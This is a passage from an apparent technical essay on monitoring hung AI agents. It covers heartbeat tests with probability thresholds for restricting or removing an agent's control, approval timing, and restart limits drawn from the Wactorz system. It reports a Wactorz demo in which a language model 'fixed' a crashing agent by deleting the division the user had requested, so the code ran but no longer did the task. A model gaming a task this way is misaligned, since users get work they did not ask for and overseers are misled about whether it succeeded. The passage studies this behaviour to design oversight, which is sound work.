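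The monitor then sends a test job with a one-minute limit. A healthy agent in such a slow batch is probably in the middle of a model call, so it might miss the limit half the time. If a hung agent misses it 99% of the time, a miss raises the probability of a hang from 5% to about 9%. With the same illustrative losses as before, that is above the 1.2% threshold for restricting the agent but below the 16% threshold for removing its control.

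The monitor sends the second question over the chat connection and allows two and a half minutes for an answer, longer than any model call should last. A healthy agent that checks for messages between calls therefore has time to finish its call and answer. If a healthy agent misses this question only 5% of the time, a second miss raises the probability of a hang to about 67%, and the monitor removes control. An agent that committed its last batch at noon and then hung would trigger the alarm at 12:03, lose access to new batches at 12:04 and lose all control at 12:06:30.

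If the second question also allowed just one minute, the same slow call could cause both misses, even though the channels are separate.

The approval system, rather than the agent, should record when the agent is waiting for approval. The approval system starts the three-minute limit when the person approves the change, so an agent that hangs before reading the approval no longer looks as if it is waiting. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents in which a question to a person survives the agent's restart and stays on a list of open questions. This makes a mistaken restart less harmful, because the agent doesn't lose its request.

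Wactorz also limits restarts. After repeated crashes, it waits longer before each new attempt, up to an hour, because the cause may be an outage that will end by itself. If an agent's code can't run at all, Wactorz reports the problem to the user instead of restarting the agent. The database agent's monitor could follow the same rules and hand the job to a person if a replacement agent stalls on the same batch.

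A restarted agent also has to show that it is doing the right work. In a demonstration, a user asked Wactorz for an agent that would count to ten and then divide by zero. The agent failed, and a language model repaired its code by removing the division. The agent then ran without errors but no longer did what the user had asked, as Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge. They present one run and no systematic measurements, so it's unclear how often such repairs succeed. After a restart, the database agent's monitor should therefore wait for a newly committed batch, and a person should check a few of the agent's corrections before it regains full control.

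The company can replace some of these judgements with its own measurements. A month of daily jobs would provide about 1,200 batch times. If none exceeded three minutes, the company could be 95% confident that the true share of such slow batches is below about one in 400. Confirming the one in 1,000 assumed above would take about 3,000 batches, or two and a half months. Real hangs are too rare to measure this way, so the company would have to rely on drills with a hung test copy.
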